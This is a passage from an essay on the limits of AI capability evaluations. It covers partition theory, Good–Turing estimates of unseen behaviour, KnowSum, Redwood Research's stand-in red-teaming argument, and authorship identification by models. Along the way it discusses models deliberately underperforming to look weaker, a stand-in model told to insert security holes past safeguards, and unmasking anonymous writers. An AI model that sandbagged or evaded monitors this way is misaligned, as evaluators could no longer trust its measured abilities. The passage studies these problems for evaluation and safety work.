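p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the model fails a test that would reveal the ability 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. If the test would reveal it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. If no task involves the ability, the probability stays at 50%, however many tests the model has taken.

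Evaluators rarely know d, the probability that their search would find a capability that is there. Apollo Research has pointed out that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". They can report how many tokens or working hours they used, but nobody knows how to convert those figures into d. Experiments with planted abilities can estimate d for those abilities, but not for one that nobody has imagined.

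### The partition theory of evaluation

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a limit in the evaluator as well as in the model. Mahran groups together all possible inputs, such as prompts, that an agent cannot tell apart, and calls this grouping the agent's partition. For example, a person with red-green colour blindness groups together some traffic lights that other people would separate. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

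The theory rests on one axiom, which is that an agent's output depends on an input only through what the agent perceives:

β(s) = E(P(s))

A model's output depends on the input only through what the model perceives, so two inputs that look the same to it must produce the same output. If the outputs differ, an evaluator can therefore conclude that the model can tell the inputs apart. Identical outputs don't prove that it can't, because the model may have noticed the difference and ignored it.

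The axiom also applies to the judge, which can give different verdicts only on things it can tell apart. Mahran illustrates this with 20 worked solutions to a problem, one for each combination of a final answer from 0 to 9 and valid or flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can distinguish ten kinds of solution instead of 20. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that solution.

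Suppose one model reads both the reasoning and the answer, and another reads only the answer. If both always reply with a valid solution that has the right final answer, their replies are identical and both pass, so the judge cannot tell that one of them also understood the reasoning. But the judge will catch a model that misreads every 8 as a 3, because that model has to give the same reply to solutions the judge knows are different.

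Mahran concludes that the distinctions an evaluator can draw limit what a test can certify. Pressing the model harder does not change that limit, but using an evaluator that draws finer distinctions does, as does adding a second evaluator that notices different things. In the example, a judge that reads only the reasoning draws no finer distinctions than the first judge, but the two together can separate all 20 solutions.

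Author identification fits this account well, because an evaluator who doesn't know who wrote a draft will find the right name and a wrong one equally plausible.

### How much follows from the axiom

The axiom is hard to dispute, partly because it defines perception very broadly, as any route by which an input affects an output. Even plain copying counts, so a model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other and passes the echo test without understanding anything. Mahran acknowledges this. Current language models can copy most prompts, so the lower bound that the echo test certifies gives almost no information about what they can do.

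The theorems are about whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is also different from whether it can solve a problem. A model must distinguish two cipher keys to handle them differently, but that doesn't give it a way to attack the cipher. The theorems can therefore rule out the ability to solve a problem but can't establish it, since a model that can't distinguish two inputs can't do a task that depends on the difference between them.

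Mahran is right that behaviour alone cannot prove a model lacks an ability, but this conclusion hardly needs the theory of partitions. An able model could give exactly the same replies as a less able one, and no test of replies could then distinguish them. The proof allows a model to turn its perceptions into outputs by any rule, even one it could not compute, so experiments on deliberate underperformance are needed to find out whether real models can imitate weaker ones this well. The conclusion also has less force for an ability that a model is not concealing and that has been missed because nobody asked for it.

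The advice to improve the evaluator instead of pushing the model harder is also too general. When Project Naptime changed the scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo's measured success rate rose from 5% to 71%. Mahran accepts that scaffolds can change a model's measured capability, and claims only that they do not improve the evaluator's judgment. But evaluators have to choose how to spend their time, and improving their judgment helps only if the model is already producing work they cannot assess.

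Sharpening an evaluator can also be easy. In the theory's terms, a person with a program that checks a recovered HAWK key is a sharper evaluator than the person alone. For author identification, a sealed list of the true authors would be enough to sharpen the evaluator.

Finally, the guarantee that a judge will catch a weaker model assumes that the judge tests every input. Mahran says this is infeasible, and he does not work out how many tests would find a gap. The theory's most practical point is that a pass from a judge who is too coarse for the task looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one, so the evaluator cannot tell from the results whether the judge missed something.

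### Estimating how much is still unseen

Statistics can put a number on part of what a search has missed. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 probes, sorts the results into types of behaviour and finds that 40 types appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next probe will show a new type is

n₁ / N = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

where n₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of probes. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park.

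To see why it works, take any one of the 1,000 probes and ask whether it showed something that the other 999 did not. It did if its type appeared only once, which is true of 40 probes. The same argument works in symbols. If a type has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in N probes is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by N gives

E[n₁] / N = Σ p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

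The right-hand side is the chance that a probe shows a type that none of the other N − 1 probes show. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, uses the same identity to estimate how often a model will encounter an unfamiliar continuation.

The 4% is a probability, not a count of what is missing. The evaluator may have missed 40 types that each appear once in 1,000 probes, or 40,000 types that each appear once in a million. Both would leave about 40 types seen once. The number of types seen twice helps to tell these cases apart, because it would be about 20 in the first case and almost certainly zero in the second. A standard formula uses these counts to predict how many new types will appear in tN further probes:

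U(t) = t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

where n₂ is the number of types seen twice, and so on. With another 1,000 probes, t is 1, and the formula predicts about 25 new types in the first case and 40 in the second. For larger t, the powers of t magnify every chance fluctuation in the counts, so statisticians use smoothed versions.

All of these figures depend on how the evaluator generates the probes. If a model writes them and never includes a question about who wrote a passage, author identification can't appear in the results. It adds nothing to the 4%, and the estimate could fall to zero after a million probes without revealing the ability. The estimate covers only what the generator would eventually write, and it also depends on how the results are labelled. If the labeller files every correct name under "invented details", the new type isn't counted.

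The calculation also requires the probes to be independent and to come from an unchanging source. Automated Capability Discovery breaks this condition because it shows the task-writing model its earlier tasks and asks for something different. For a valid estimate, an evaluator would need a separate set of probes, each written without access to the earlier ones.

### Counting the theorems a model knows

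*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of estimate to language models. To estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name, its method, KnowSum, sends the model the same prompt 30,000 times, requesting 20 theorems each time. It checks each name against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merges different names for the same theorem, and counts how often each theorem appears. It then uses a smoothed formula to predict how many more theorems would appear in a further set of answers 100 times as large.

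ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. When the method included theorems the models had not yet named, it estimated totals of 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o, which put GPT-4o ahead. GPT-4o had named a larger share of its theorems only rarely, which suggested that more answers from it would include new ones.

To test the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The predictions were close, but they extended at most three times beyond the observed data, whereas the published totals extend 100 times beyond it. Some of those totals are also inconsistent. For the small model Mistral 7B, the method estimated 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases in total, although the second category includes the first.

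The estimates also measure how varied a model's answers are, which is not the same as what it knows. The estimate was about 200 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 1,330 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, probably because Claude kept giving the same famous examples. Clearer instructions and longer lists also raised the estimated totals, which suggests that the method estimates what one prompt would eventually produce rather than everything the model knows.

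Li and colleagues limit their claims to knowledge that can be counted and checked, and note that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. An ability such as finding a new attack on a cipher has no obvious unit to count. The method is most useful for deciding when to stop a particular search. Running more probes is worthwhile if 40 of the last 1,000 showed something unique, but if none did, the evaluator should change the prompt or the generator.

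### Testing a substitute that is at least as dangerous

To inform a decision about releasing a model, evaluators may not need to know everything it can do, only how much harm its actual users could cause. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle establish this for misuse, provided evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions in more detail.

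Redwood Research describes four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a test task that resembles the real situation, draws out the best performance it can, and uses the result to estimate a limit for the real measure. The crucial step is a substitution. In place of the real users, the developer tests someone at least as dangerous. If r(u) is the harm that user u could cause with the model and a is the substitute, the argument needs

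r(u) ≤ r(a) for every real user u

A test team can stand in for a model's real users. If the harm the team can cause is tolerable, so is the harm any real user can cause, even if the model has abilities that neither would ever find. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for terrorists who act alone. The team has more people and probably more skill, and can read the same published research.

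The developer can similarly test a stand-in that has been told to misbehave, in case the real model behaves worse in use than in testing. In Redwood's example, a test team instructs a model to insert security holes while the developer's safeguards are running, and measures how many get through. This shows what a hostile model might achieve without establishing whether the real one is hostile.

Testing for harms instead of skills can reveal some capabilities that nobody thought to test. For example, a developer who knows the identity of an anonymous critic could ask a test team to uncover it by any means. The team might discover that the model can identify authors from their writing, even if nobody had listed that ability. But the developer still has to think of unmasking people as a harm.

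### Where the substitution fails

A test team's results can become out of date because people keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research says no test team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. If a model stays on the developer's secure servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to what it finds. This does not work for a model that anyone can download or that someone has stolen. Barnett and Thiergart add that a government may have more resources than the evaluators, and that outsiders cannot tell how capable its specialists are.

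Models can also have skills that people cannot demonstrate or judge. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that recognises the owner of an anonymous Twitter account from the account's style and content, which a hurried human tester would be unlikely to do. Training a model on human examples would not bring out such a skill, and might teach it a worse strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so an agent that copied the experts would have given up an approach that suited it.

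A developer with few test tasks can run into the same problem the blue team had with Oak, whose hacking score did not improve after training on other tests. In Redwood's example, a developer trains a model on five of its ten dangerous tasks and keeps the other five for measurement. The only task about colluding with other models is in the second group, so the model gets no training on collusion.

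Comparing a test team with attackers is also a poor guide to accidental discoveries. Suppose one user in 100,000 happens to use a model in a way that reveals a new ability. A team of 100 typical users would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while about 100 of ten million users would find it. Greater skill may not make up for this if the discovery depends on having particular material, such as Piper's old drafts. Once a user publishes such a discovery, attackers can use it too, until the developer repeats its tests.

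### Open-ended use and monitoring after release

Developers can imitate some of this variety before release by inviting people from many fields to use a model on their own unfinished work, without a set task, and report anything that surprises them. Participants would need access to a version with little chat training, since the early reports of author identification came from a base model. Unsupervised steering can also reveal unexpected behaviour without researchers specifying what to look for, but they still choose the prompts and may not recognise their own name in the output.

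Open-ended use is better at producing leads than at measuring how common or reliable an ability is. Author identification went from anecdote to measurement without anyone planning it. Users told stories, janus measured the probability of one name, and Desai and colleagues eventually tested 18,677 texts. Evaluators can now include the task in their standard suites and rerun it on every new model. They would have reason to rerun it often, because Fable 5.2's identification rate on Reddit comments was 14 percentage points higher than that of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

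After release, some users notice new abilities quickly. Piper found this one while running her usual tests on a new model, and The Argument reports that a week earlier the previous version had named a different writer for one of the same passages. Developers could systematically collect such reports from users and search their own records for signs of unexpected skills. Searching the records would be difficult in this case, because a conversation where someone pastes in a text and gets a name looks the same whether or not the name is right. Someone who has just identified an anonymous critic also has little reason to report it.

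Discovering a capability after release may be too late for some of the people it affects. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old writing from the internet does not remove it from existing models. Rewriting a text with another model gave only partial protection, lowering Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%. Developers of hosted models could train them to decline these requests, which the Claude models in the study refused less than 2% of the time. Developers of open models cannot see how people use them, and cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.
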